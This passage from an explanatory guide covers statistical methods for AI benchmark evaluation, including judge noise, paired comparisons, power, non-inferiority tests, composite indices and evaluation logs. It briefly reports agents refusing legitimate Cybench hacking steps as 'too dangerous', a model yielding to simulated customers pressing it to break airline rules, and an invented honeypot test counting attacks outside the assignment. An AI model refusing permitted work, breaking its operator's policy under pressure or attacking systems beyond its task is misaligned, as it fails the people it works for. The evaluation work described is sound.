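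On 141 items from the safety benchmark AILuminate, for example, Messing found that disagreement between judges about particular items made up 44% of the variance, while the wording of the prompt made up about 4%. The judges' share depends on the statistical method (a mixed model like the one above put it at 87%), but judges were the largest source either way. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by about half at nine times the cost, and a design with 120 times the cost would reduce it by only another 3%. In Kaplan's tests of two small models, by contrast, most of the noise came from the models' own answers, so adding questions would help more than improving the judge.

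The scoring method can also change how much a score depends on the choice of judge. When Messing had judges rate political answers on a scale from 1 to 5, differences in their overall strictness explained 1.7% of the variance. That share rose to 20.7% when the judges had to choose between two answers. An evaluator who uses a judge for a benchmark like GDPval, which compares pairs of documents, should run a pilot with at least three judges before trusting an interval from one.

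### Errors outside the interval

A sampling interval accounts for chance variation but not for errors that shift the score in the same direction on every run. Three such errors are common enough to check for separately.

Bad items can shift a score by more than its margin of error. A score of 80% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified has a confidence interval of about ±3.5 points, but GPT-5.2 gained 6.2 points from almost impossible tasks. Missing items can also mislead. Messing gives the example of a toxic-language test with no coded hate speech, which could produce a precise result that leaves out part of the problem.

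Contamination makes a score look more precise as well as higher. Suppose a model's true accuracy on 200 items is 80%, which gives an interval of ±5.5 points. If leaked answers raise its score to 95%, the interval shrinks to ±3.0 points and lies far above the true value. Repeated trials don't help, because the model gets the memorized items right every time.

A confidence interval calculated from runs in one scaffold doesn't include the variation between scaffolds. Messing reanalyzed 22,198 Terminal-Bench 2.0 trials, covering 17 models in six scaffolds, and estimated that a model's score typically moves by 3.5 points depending on how well the scaffold suits it. For a score of 80% on 89 tasks, including this variation would widen the interval from ±8.3 to ±10.8 points. The wider interval is appropriate for claims about the model's performance across scaffolds. A company that will use the model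 only in its own coding assistant can use the narrower interval if it ran the test in that assistant.

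## Comparing models on one benchmark and on many

Suppose models A and B each take the same 500-item test once. A scores 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78.6% to 85.4%. B scores 78%, with an interval of 74.4% to 81.6%. The intervals overlap by three points, so it's tempting to call the result a tie. The item-level results show why that would be a mistake:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
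| A right | 360 | 50 |
| A wrong | 30 | 60 |

The models agree on 420 items, which give no information about which one is better. On the other 80, A wins 50 and B wins 30. If the models were equally good, each of those 80 items would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 3% of the time.

Requiring that two models' 95% confidence intervals not overlap is too strict a test of whether their scores differ, for two reasons. First, the intervals overlap unless the gap exceeds the sum of the two margins of error, but chance is unlikely to push one score up and the other down by that much at once. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, a gap is significant at 2.77 standard errors, but the intervals overlap until it reaches 3.92. Second, both models are scored on the same items, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores and changes the gap much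 less.

If two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is statistically significant. But some charts use narrower error bars, such as Epoch AI's, which extend one standard error on each side of a score. When two of these bars barely miss each other, two equally good models would still show a gap at least that large about 16% of the time.

### The paired difference

A paired comparison subtracts one model's score from the other's on each item and then averages the differences. To find its standard error, let a be the distance of A's score on an item from A's average, and let b be the same for B. The difference between the models is then a − b away from its own average, and

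(a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab

Averaged over all items, a² becomes A's variance, σA², and b² becomes σB². The average of ab is the covariance, which equals ρσAσB, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' item scores. Averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n:

variance of the paired difference = (σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB) / n

An unpaired comparison leaves out the last term. Suppose both models have a standard deviation of 0.4, as they would with pass-or-fail scores of 80%, and that ρ is 0.5 and n is 500. Then

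paired standard error = √((0.16 + 0.16 − 0.16) / 500) = 1.8 points

unpaired standard error = √((0.16 + 0.16) / 500) = 2.5 points

An unpaired comparison would need 1,000 items to be as precise as the paired one. Miller calls the reduction in variance from pairing "free" because the evaluator already has the data. The reduction depends on the models scoring poorly on the same items, which they usually do. If the items come in clusters, the evaluator can apply the clustered formula to the differences between the models' scores on each item.

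### Power

The power of a test is its probability of detecting a true difference of a given size. In the paired example, a measured gap has to be at least 3.5 points (1.96 standard errors) to be significant. If the true gap were exactly 3.5 points, the test would detect it only half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

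detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error of the difference

This gives 5.0 points for the paired design and 7.1 for the unpaired one. A low-power test also exaggerates the gaps it detects. If the true gap were two points, the paired test would detect it about 20% of the time, and in those cases the measured gap would be at least 3.5 points.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of items needed:

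n = 7.85 × (σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB) / gap²

With the same variances and correlation, detecting a three-point gap takes about 1,400 questions, and a one-point gap takes about 12,600. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions when the variance is slightly lower, and suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. Many agentic benchmarks are far smaller. With one trial on each of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, the smallest gap that can be reliably detected between two models scoring around 50% is about 17 points, again assuming a correlation of 0.5.

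An evaluator should do this calculation before paying for a run. If the smallest gap that would change the decision is five points and the test can detect only gaps of 17 points or more, the evaluator needs more items, more trials or another benchmark.

### Item noise and answer noise

Repeated trials do little for the standard error of a single score, but they can do much more for a comparison. Suppose each model's variance of 0.16 again consists of 0.10 between items (item noise) and 0.06 within items (answer noise). Pairing cancels most of the item noise, because both models struggle with mostly the same items. If 0.04 remains, the variance of the difference is 0.04 from the items plus 0.06 from each model's answers, which adds up to the same 0.16 as before. Only the answer noise shrinks with more trials:

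| Trials per item | Standard error of one score | Standard error of the paired difference | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| No limit | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the two kinds of noise, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, answer noise was usually larger than item noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the item part of the standard error was typically less than half the answer part. For HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, Wang gives these figures for typical pairs of models:

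| Method | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The gains can be larger still for two versions of one model. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. With one answer per question, the gap between them was 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5 standard errors. *Signal and Noise*, a study of 465 open-weight models, also found consistent improvements from averaging over checkpoints.

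Wang warns developers who watch scores during training that even if one version stays ahead of another for thousands of steps, the lead could disappear on a different set of items. A lead that lasts that long isn't answer noise, but all the scores come from the same items.

Wang also offers a rule of thumb that, with one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. For two models with equal variances, this assumes a correlation of 0.5 between their scores. The rule held on many benchmarks, but they all measured correctness and Wang did not adjust for clusters, so it may not hold for refusal or conduct tests.

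### When the rival's item results are missing

Developers usually publish a rival's score without the item-level results, so outsiders can't compare the two models question by question. The safe method is to calculate a standard error for each score and combine the two as if the models had been tested on different questions. This usually overstates the noise, so a statistically significant gap is convincing, but a gap that falls short may still be real. Wang's rule gives a more realistic estimate of the noise.

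The two methods often lead to the same conclusion. Artificial Analysis ran each Terminal-Bench 4.0 task three times and reported 59.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 52.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 39.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra leads Fable by 7.1 points. Ignoring the benefit of the repeats, the standard error of that gap is 8.6 points unpaired and about 6 by Wang's rule, so the gap is not significant either way. Astra's 19.2-point lead over Sol is more than twice the larger standard error, so it is probably not due to chance.

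In that case, one organization ran every model in the same scaffold. When two scores come from different developers, neither standard error accounts for differences in settings. Epoch AI notes that people who run benchmarks often don't report the prompt or temperature, which makes it hard to work out why published scores differ.

If customers can use the rival's model, the best solution is to run it. The evaluator may not need every item. In the 500-item example, running the rival on a random 250 items and pairing the results gives the same standard error as an unpaired comparison on all 500, and it removes the difference in settings. If the rival's model isn't available, the evaluator should present the comparison as approximate and avoid ranking models on small gaps.

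### Has the new model got worse?

A developer checking for regressions can count the items that only the old model passed (losses) and the items that only the new model passed (gains). *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends a one-sided version of McNemar's test, which gives the probability of at least that many losses if each changed item were equally likely to be a loss or a gain. With 50 losses and 30 gains, that probability is less than 2%, which is good evidence of a regression.

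But a model can get worse without the difference being statistically significant. Suppose the new model scores 0.5 points lower on the 500 items, with a standard error of 1.8. That difference is far from significant, but a true loss of three points could easily produce it. With only 50 items, even a measured drop of ten points would not be significant. If "no significant difference" were enough to pass, a developer could pass any model by using a small enough test.

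The solution is to decide in advance how large a loss would matter and then test whether the data rule it out. This is called a non-inferiority test, and the chosen loss is the margin. The model passes if

measured change − 1.645 × standard error > −margin

The left side is the lower end of a 90% interval, and a model whose true loss equals the margin has only a 5% chance of passing. With a margin of two points, the possible results look like this:

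| Measured change | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.4 to +0.4 | Pass |
| −0.5 | −3.4 to +2.4 | Inconclusive, so collect more data |
| −1.2 | −1.8 to −0.6 | Pass, with a real but tolerable loss |
| −4.0 | −5.5 to −2.5 | Fail |

The case in the third row occurs in practice. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, compares the two languages using an equivalence margin of 10 points. Four models showed statistically detectable gaps between the languages, but none was larger than 4.8 points, so all four still met the standard for equivalence.

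The margin should be based on the decision being made. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering and computing researchers, suggests using something like a service agreement or a known level of noise instead of a round number. Its recipe uses the ordinary 95% interval, which makes the test slightly stricter. The evaluator must set the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to choose one that the interval fits within. A reviewer of *PRISM* (2026), a study of ways to steer models that use tools, suggested a seven-point margin after the results were in, and the paper reported that analysis as exploratory.

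Ruling out a small loss takes many items. If the two models are truly equal, the number needed for an 80% chance of passing is

n = 6.18 × disagreement rate / margin²

where the disagreement rate is the share of items that only one of the models gets right. At a rate of 16%, a three-point margin takes about 1,100 items and a two-point margin about 2,470.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent. In Singh's own experiment, two compressed versions of one model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 GSM8K problems but disagreed on 17.7% of them. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within two points would take 2,730 items, but the true number is probably higher. Equivalence requires ruling out a gain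 of that size as well as a loss, and 2,730 items would give only about a 60% chance of doing both. An 80% chance would take around 3,780 items.

Singh also recommends reporting churn, the share of items whose result changed in either direction. Across 1,707 comparisons of compressed and original models, churn was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they still got different items right. Churn may matter to a customer whose task used to work, even if average accuracy hasn't changed.

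Some churn is only answer noise, though. In the 500-item example, two runs of the same model would disagree on 12% of the items, so a 16% disagreement between the old and new models is less alarming than it looks. Kaplan starts with a null test that compares two independent samples from one model. The difference should be close to zero, and its spread shows how much apparent change is noise.

When a release has to pass several benchmarks, each test needs high power. If a model is truly as good as its predecessor on ten independent benchmarks, and each test has an 80% chance of showing it, the model will pass all ten 11% of the time. For the model to pass all ten 80% of the time, each test needs a power of about 98%.

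### Forty rows at once

A launch page with 40 rows gives chance 40 opportunities to produce a striking result. If two models were equally good on every row and the rows were independent, the probability of at least one result below the 5% threshold would be

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

On average, two rows would pass. A developer who picked those two for a headline would be reporting noise.

Correlation between rows lowers the 87% chance of at least one false result. If the 40 rows were ten groups of four identical rows, the chance would fall to 40%, and if all 40 were identical, to 5%. The average number of false results would still be two, but they would occur in clusters. A reader who saw one model ahead on four coding rows might mistake them for four separate confirmations.

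The risk depends on whether the rows share their chance errors. Rows that come from the same runs, such as full completion and partial credit on OSWorld 2.0, do share them. Two benchmarks with separate items can have independent errors even if they rank models almost identically, so the strong correlations between benchmarks across many models do little to reduce the risk.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 40 rows, each row needs a p-value below 0.00125 instead of 0.05. Holm's method is slightly less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next smallest with 0.05/39, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Both methods work however the rows are correlated, but they reduce power. Under Bonferroni, the smallest detectable gap in the paired example rises from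 5.0 points to 7.3.

Chandrahas compared the published MMLU scores of nine models, which make 36 pairs, using unpaired tests and Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. Before correction, all eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were significant at the 5% level. After correction, three were not, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o. Some of these three might have stayed significant in paired tests, but those need item-level results, which weren't public.

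Alternatively, the evaluator can name a few primary rows before the run. With two primary rows, the chance of a false result is under 10% without any correction, and splitting the threshold between them brings it back to 5%. The evaluator still publishes the other rows but treats surprising results in them as leads to follow up. Naming primary rows keeps more power for the important comparisons, but readers need evidence that the evaluator chose them before the run, such as a dated plan.

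Naming primary rows suits a release with a few clear decisions, such as the example company's choice of model for its coding assistant and office agent. Correcting for multiple comparisons suits a leaderboard, where readers might compare any two models. Neither method suits a safety alarm, because a stricter threshold makes real harm easier to miss. For an alarm, the evaluator should keep the ordinary threshold and retest whatever it flags, preferably on new items.

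Kaplan did something similar in a study of how fine-tuning changes a model's behavior. In a first run covering seven kinds of behavior, the overall score didn't change, but two of the seven shifted clearly. Because Kaplan had chosen those two after seeing the results, he wrote new questions for them and reported only the results from the new questions.

Counting how many benchmarks each model wins can mislead, because it ignores whether the differences are statistically significant. In a hypothetical example from Miller, one model scores 3.1 points lower than another on HumanEval and 2.7 points lower on MGSM, but 2.5 points higher on MATH. Only the MATH difference is significant, because MATH has 5,000 questions.

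### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

A composite score avoids the problem of many rows by combining them into one number. The Intelligence Index is a weighted average, with a quarter of the weight on each of four categories. Artificial Analysis lists these inputs for version 5.0.1, from November 2026:

| Evaluation | Category | Items | Trials | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Knowledge work | 91 | 1 | 15% |
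| AutomationBench-AA | Knowledge work | 657 | 1 | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Knowledge work | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Coding | 132 | 3 | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 66 | 3 | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Science | 70 | 3 | 15% |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Science | 40 | 5 | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience | General | 3,000 | 1 | 15% |
| HLE-Diamond | General | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |

Most inputs to the index are percentages, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. Artificial Analysis converts this rating to a scale on which 500 Elo becomes 0 and 2,500 becomes 100. A gain of 90 Elo points, about the size of Astra's gain over Sol, adds 4.5 points on that scale and 0.7 points on the index.

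The index's weights are a judgment about what matters. When the BenchScope study randomly reweighted an older leaderboard, the top model often changed. Very different models can also get the same total. Raschka, who tracks the index on his website, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 26.0 overall but 40.6 in knowledge work and 13.0 in science. A company choosing a model for laboratory work would learn more from the science score than from the total.

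If the inputs' errors are independent, the standard error of a weighted average is

√(w₁²SE₁² + w₂²SE₂² + …)

where each w is a weight and each SE is the standard error of that input. Artificial Analysis has estimated a 95% interval of less than ±1% for its index, based on more than ten repeats with certain models. Repeats capture answer noise but not item noise, and 70% of the weight is on evaluations with fewer than 150 items. If item scores had a standard deviation of 0.4 on every input, the formula would give a standard error of 1.4 points and an interval of ±2.7. This is a rough figure, since an Elo rating isn't an average of item scores. But it suggests that a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that a model would also do better on new tasks of the same kinds.

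A new version of the index can change the scores more than a new model does. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the index was at version 4.1.1, and Astra scored 61, the same as its predecessor. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* carried the verdict that Astra used fewer tokens for similar performance but cost more. Within days, version 4.3 gave Astra 53:

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 |
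|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 |

Every score in the table fell because the new versions replaced easier tests with harder ones. Astra's score fell least, which turned a tie with Sol into a six-point lead and moved Astra from behind Opus 5 to ahead of it. About four of the six points come from Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Astra leads by 19 points, and the non-hallucination score, where Artificial Analysis found that Astra hallucinated far less than Sol. These two inputs have a combined weight of 15%.

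Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 of its index the day after Astra's launch, and Astra's lead over Sol went from zero to four points. The company says it had planned the changes for months and had held them back to keep the index stable through several launches. The changes look sensible, since they removed the saturated GPQA Diamond and doubled the weight on private test sets to 40%. Still, the timing is open to a fair objection, because changing an index just after a prominent result is a bit like choosing a margin after seeing the data. Publishing a new model's score on both versions would let readers see how much of its lead depends on the change.

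Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that version 4.1.1 of the index, a minor update that mainly replaced the judge models, raised scores slightly. Anyone quoting the index should therefore give the version number and compare only scores from that version.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks without fixed weights or a complete set of scores for every model. According to Epoch AI, it estimates how hard the benchmarks are relative to one another by using models that have taken more than one of them. In simplified form, each benchmark has a curve:

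expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Suppose every slope is 1 and an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0. Model X scores 88% on it, so its capability is 2. X scores 50% on a harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 2. Model Y was run only on the harder benchmark and scores 73%, so its capability is 3. Both models are now on the same scale, and the curve predicts that Y would score about 95% on the easy benchmark. In practice, a program fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together.

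This makes the ECI better than a fixed average for comparing models from different years, because new benchmarks can take over as old ones saturate. Epoch AI uses it to show that GPT-4 led for roughly a year after March 2023, while no later model has led for much more than three months. Epoch AI also explains that a benchmark with a steep slope is likely to saturate quickly, while one with a shallow slope can separate models over a wider range of capability.

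The method describes each model with one number, so a model that is strong in coding and weak in science gets a value that fits neither well. The estimate also depends on which scores are available, so a developer could raise it by publishing only a model's best results.

Epoch AI's table gives a lower and an upper bound for each model's ECI, but an overlap between two models' intervals doesn't prove that the models are tied. An ECI value isn't a percentage, so a gap between two models is easier to interpret when the curves are used to convert it into expected scores on familiar benchmarks.

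Adding harder benchmarks lowered Astra's Intelligence Index score from 61 to 53. It doesn't lower every model's ECI in the same way, because the ECI fit gives harder benchmarks a higher difficulty. But each new result can shift the whole fit, including the values of models that nobody has retested, so a comparison over time should take all its values from the same edition of the table.

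## The results table and the record behind it

Meta's 2023 model LLaMA 65B has two published MMLU scores, 63.7% and 48.8%. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) explains that they came from different evaluation harnesses. Neither is wrong, but a reader who compared one of them with a rival model's score from the other harness could easily rank the models in the wrong order. Printing the evaluation conditions next to each score in the results table prevents this.

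### The fields of a row

A complete row has 12 fields. Each one rules out a particular mistake:

| Field | Mistake a reader could make without it |
|---|---|
| Benchmark and version | Ranking a score on an easy release above one on a harder release |
| Items run and excluded | Taking a score on a convenient subset for a score on the whole benchmark |
| Metric | Taking partial credit for finished work |
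| Model checkpoint and safeguards | Expecting abilities that the released version blocks |
| Reasoning effort | Expecting the top score at the cheaper default setting |
| Scaffold version | Crediting the model with a gain that came from a new tool |
| Budget | Concluding that a model can't do a task when it only ran out of turns |
| Trials | Taking the best of five attempts for a typical one |
| Score | Assuming that a blank cell hides nothing |
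| Interval and its method | Ranking two models on a gap of two tasks |
| Who ran it | Taking a developer's own result for an independent check |
| Date | Applying the score to a model that has changed since |

The choice of metric alone can reverse a ranking. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, OpenAI reports both a raw score and a length-adjusted score, which subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Among five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score (64.2) but the lowest adjusted score (50.9), because its answers averaged 4,222 characters.

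Reporting the inputs to a score also lets readers check it. For GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's table lists an average length of 3,818 characters, but the text below it gives 3,893. The length penalty is 1.47 points per 500 characters. Only the table's figure reproduces the published adjusted score of 51.8 from the raw score of 57.2, so the text is probably wrong.

A results table can exaggerate one model's lead over another if it omits the limits on each run. OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench from 20 flaws found in Chrome's JavaScript engine between June and August 2026. At each model's best effort setting, the results table lists 39.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a sevenfold difference. According to a footnote, Sol's score is an artifact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, and Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Astra's score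 is about 3.4 times that.

The table doesn't give the number of trials either. If each flaw counts as one pass-or-fail item, one attempt at each of the 20 could only produce a multiple of 5%, so OpenAI must have averaged several attempts. Ten attempts per flaw is the smallest number that fits all three scores, but readers shouldn't have to work this out.

The number of items matters just as much. On OpenAI's difficult extremism prompts, the share of acceptable replies fell from 1.000 for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 0.925 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI writes that most of the declines in that table are not statistically significant, but it doesn't say which ones are significant or how many items each category had. If this category had 40 prompts, GPT-5.5 failed three that its predecessor passed. If both models were equally likely to fail, all three failures would fall on GPT-5.5 one time in eight. With 400 prompts,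 GPT-5.5 would have failed 30, too many to plausibly attribute to chance.

### Three completed rows

The example company, which chose its suite by the decisions it has to make, could report three of its tests as follows. All the results, settings, version numbers and dates are invented:

| Field | Static test | Agentic test | Safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and version | AA-Omniscience, October 2026 questions | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Company's honeypot test, version 1.2 |
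| Items | 3,000 run, none excluded | 65 run, one excluded because its reference solution failed | 60 run, none excluded |
| Metric | Share correct, wrong and declined | Average success, and share solved in all five trials (pass^5) | Trials with an attack outside the assignment |
| Checkpoint | Release candidate 3, safeguards on | Release candidate 3, safeguards on | Release candidate 3, safeguards off |
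| Effort | Medium (default) | High | Maximum |
| Scaffold | No tools, question template 5 | Company's coding assistant 8.2, commit 41fa9d | Command-line scaffold 2.0, commit c07b3e |
| Budget per trial | 32,000 output tokens | 8 hours | 6 hours |
| Trials per item | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Score | 53.0% correct, 16.0% wrong, 31.0% declined | 56.0% average, 36.9% pass^5 | 0 of 300 |
| 95% interval and method | 51.2–54.8% correct, 14.7–17.4% wrong (Wilson) | 45.8–66.2% average (from task averages), 26.2–49.1% pass^5 (Wilson) | At most 1.0% of trials (exact bound, independent trials) |
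| Run by | An outside evaluator | The company | The company |
| Date | 1 December 2026 | 3–5 December 2026 | 7 December 2026 |

The static row shows that, without search, the model answered 53% of AA-Omniscience's questions correctly, got 16% wrong and declined the rest. That doesn't mean the model is wrong 16% of the time for customers, who ask different questions, many of them easier, and often have search switched on.

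The company can use the agentic row to write, "In our coding assistant, the model completed 56% of attempts at Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks, and solved just over a third of the tasks on every attempt." This result doesn't show that the model performs as well as GPT-6 Astra, even though OpenAI reports 57.9% for Astra on the same version, because OpenAI's figure is the best at any effort setting and Astra didn't run in this company's assistant. The interval is also consistent with a model ten points weaker. To decide whether to switch models, the company needs the same row for its current model and the paired difference between the two models.

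The safety row supports the claim "The model never attacked the planted system in 300 trials on 60 very hard hacking problems." It does not support "The model attacks outside systems less than 1% of the time." If the model always behaves the same way on a given problem, the effective sample size is 60, and the upper bound rises to about 5% of problems. Neither bound applies to other tempting targets, such as a customer's unlocked database.

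### What developers report

Developers already publish many of these fields, but inconsistently. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the number of trials behind some results, such as five per question on GPQA Diamond and 15 per task on Terminal-Bench. OpenAI's results table for Astra has no column for trials and no intervals, although the page reports SRE-Bench results separately for one attempt and four. Adding the number of items, the number of trials and an interval to each row would answer most of the questions the table leaves open.

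OpenAI's scaffold details range from complete to vague. For FrontierCode, the launch page includes the full message that Astra received, so another team could reuse it. For ARC-AGI-3, the page doesn't list the two settings that OpenAI changed in its harness, so readers have to look them up in ARC Prize's report.

OpenAI also handles refusals by Anthropic's Fable models in three ways on the same page. It leaves Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 out of three life-science benchmarks because they refuse most of the questions. On HealthBench Professional, it lets Claude Opus 5 answer when Fable 5.1 refuses. On ExploitGym, the scores in the Fable columns come from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. Each choice is defensible, and OpenAI discloses all three in footnotes. But someone who read only the table would think that Fable 5.1 customers could get the 30.4% listed for it on ExploitGym, and would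 see blank cells for Claude Opus 5 on the life-science tests with no explanation.

In Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, every result comes from the final snapshot with safeguards on unless otherwise stated. This default saves space and works as long as each exception appears beside its score. Anthropic also reports that it ran most of the evaluations itself. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI compares the model with the latest versions of older models and warns that their scores may differ slightly from those published at launch. A reader tracking progress should therefore take the older and newer models' scores from the same card.

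The GPT-5.5 card also gives reasons for dropping tests. OpenAI stopped using two tests of whether a monitor can understand a model's reasoning. In one, the monitor and the grader were checking for different things, and in the other, the grading was unreliable. OpenAI also removed two image tests because other evaluations cover the same harms. Readers can't verify these reasons, but giving none is worse, since the developer might have dropped a test because the new model did badly on it.

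### The record behind a row

Each row should point to a stored record that would let another evaluator recalculate the score. It needs at least:

- The full configuration of the model, scaffold and machines.
- The commit hashes of the evaluation harness and the grading code.
- A log of every trial, including failed and repeated ones.
- The notes from the transcript review, with the decisions people made.
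- A changelog of corrections.

*Every Eval Ever* offers a common format for much of this. Each run gets a unique identifier and a file with four blocks: who produced the result, which model they tested, the settings, and the scores with their metrics. An optional companion file holds the results for individual items. Unknown settings stay blank rather than getting a default that may be wrong.

By May 2026, the project had collected results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks from 31 source formats. On average across those formats, only 23% of records gave the temperature and 27% gave the platform that served the model. Counting every record equally, only 2% gave the platform. That 2% mostly reflects one source, alphaXiv, which supplied 71% of the records, but the 27% average shows that missing platform information is widespread.

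Item-level records can show why two runs of the same benchmark produced different scores. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared each answer with the official log. On one reasoning test, the official log for the model Pythia contained only empty answers, which all scored zero, but in the rerun the model produced text and scored slightly above zero. On another test, the two runs used the same procedure but drew different items because a data-processing tool had changed the order of the rows. With only the total scores, an evaluator might have attributed either difference to randomness.

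### Reading the logs

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several other groups, recommends stating the purpose, organizing the logs, reading some of them, sharpening the question, building a scanner, validating it, and then using the results. A scanner is a program or judge model that searches the logs for a pattern.

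Their example begins with a surprisingly low score on Cybench, whose 40 hacking tasks the researchers had run ten times each. When they read some of the low-scoring transcripts, they found that the agent sometimes declined a step as "too dangerous" or gave up halfway. They first searched for refusals using words such as "sorry" and "not able", but the models had refused in many other ways, so they had a judge model sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to a complete one.

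The judge's category matched a researcher's label in 99.0% of 400 cases. The paper leaves some doubt about what this figure measures, because it names GPT-5 as the judge in one sentence and credits the result to Claude Sonnet 4 in the next. The researchers also used the validation cases to improve their definition of an indirect refusal, then tested the new definition on the same cases. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, advise validating on cases not used in the refinement.

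Log review can change a published result more than a statistical correction can. Kirgis and colleagues looked for airline tasks in tau-bench that almost no model passed, or that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. They checked these by hand and classed 25 of the 50 airline tasks as flawed. Nine had answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or grading. Removing the flawed tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%.

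Dropping tasks that nearly every model fails would raise the average even if those tasks were hard but not flawed, so the finding depends on the manual check. The flawed half measured little, adding only 0.4 tasks to the average model's total. A pass^5 of 20.8% on all 50 tasks is 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% on the remaining 25 is 10.

The logs also revealed a difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, which had similar pass^5 scores. In the 13 sound tasks where a simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's rules, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. A company choosing a customer-service agent would want that result in its own row of the table.

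### Correcting the table

Corrections can affect any field, not just the score. Six days after publishing the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in its section on multi-agent tests. No score changed, but anyone who had repeated the test with the 1M limit would have run a different experiment.

A useful changelog entry records the row, the old and new values, the reason, the date, and whether any conclusion changes. For example, in its note on the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI gives the date of an update and says it added information about API safeguards.

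Under the rules Batzner and colleagues propose for their collection, nobody edits an accepted record. A correction becomes a new record, and the old one gets a link to it. A retracted record stays in place with a flag and a short reason. This keeps earlier analyses reproducible, because researchers can still find the exact numbers behind them. When two valid runs disagree, the collection keeps both, as it does with LLaMA's two MMLU scores.

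### Who can see the logs

Publishing every log would make a table easy to check, but it would also reveal the test questions and often correct solutions, which a future model could train on. Logs from biology and cybersecurity tests may contain instructions that would help an attacker, and logs based on real work may contain personal data or trade secrets.

For an ordinary public benchmark, these drawbacks are small, and the developer should release the logs. For private or hazardous tests, Kirgis and colleagues recommend redaction and controlled access for independent evaluators. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their evaluations with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes.

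If the evaluator redacts the commands in a hacking transcript, a reader can no longer tell whether the model solved the problem or copied the answer. A safer release would list each item's result under a random code. Readers could then recalculate the score and its uncertainty interval, and compare two models item by item, without seeing the questions.

Some formats identify each item by a hash of the question and reference answer. This can leak the answer key, because someone who has a multiple-choice question could try each option until the hash matches. Random codes are better identifiers for private tests.

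A trusted reviewer with access to the full logs can check much more:

1. Count the trials in the log store and compare them with the table, to find runs that the developer left out.
2. Run the grading code again on the stored answers and recalculate the score.
3. Choose transcripts at random, including successes that the developer's scanner didn't flag.
4. Read every excluded item and decide whether the stated reason is true.
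5. Compare the tested checkpoint and scaffold with the versions in the table.

The reviewer should choose the sample, since a developer could pick transcripts that look good. The reviewer should publish what they checked, what they couldn't check and any disagreement with the developer. Readers still have to trust the reviewer, and a developer that controls the log store could withhold a run. Having the reviewer repeat a small part of the test is a stronger check, though it costs more.

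### The EU Code of Practice and STREAM

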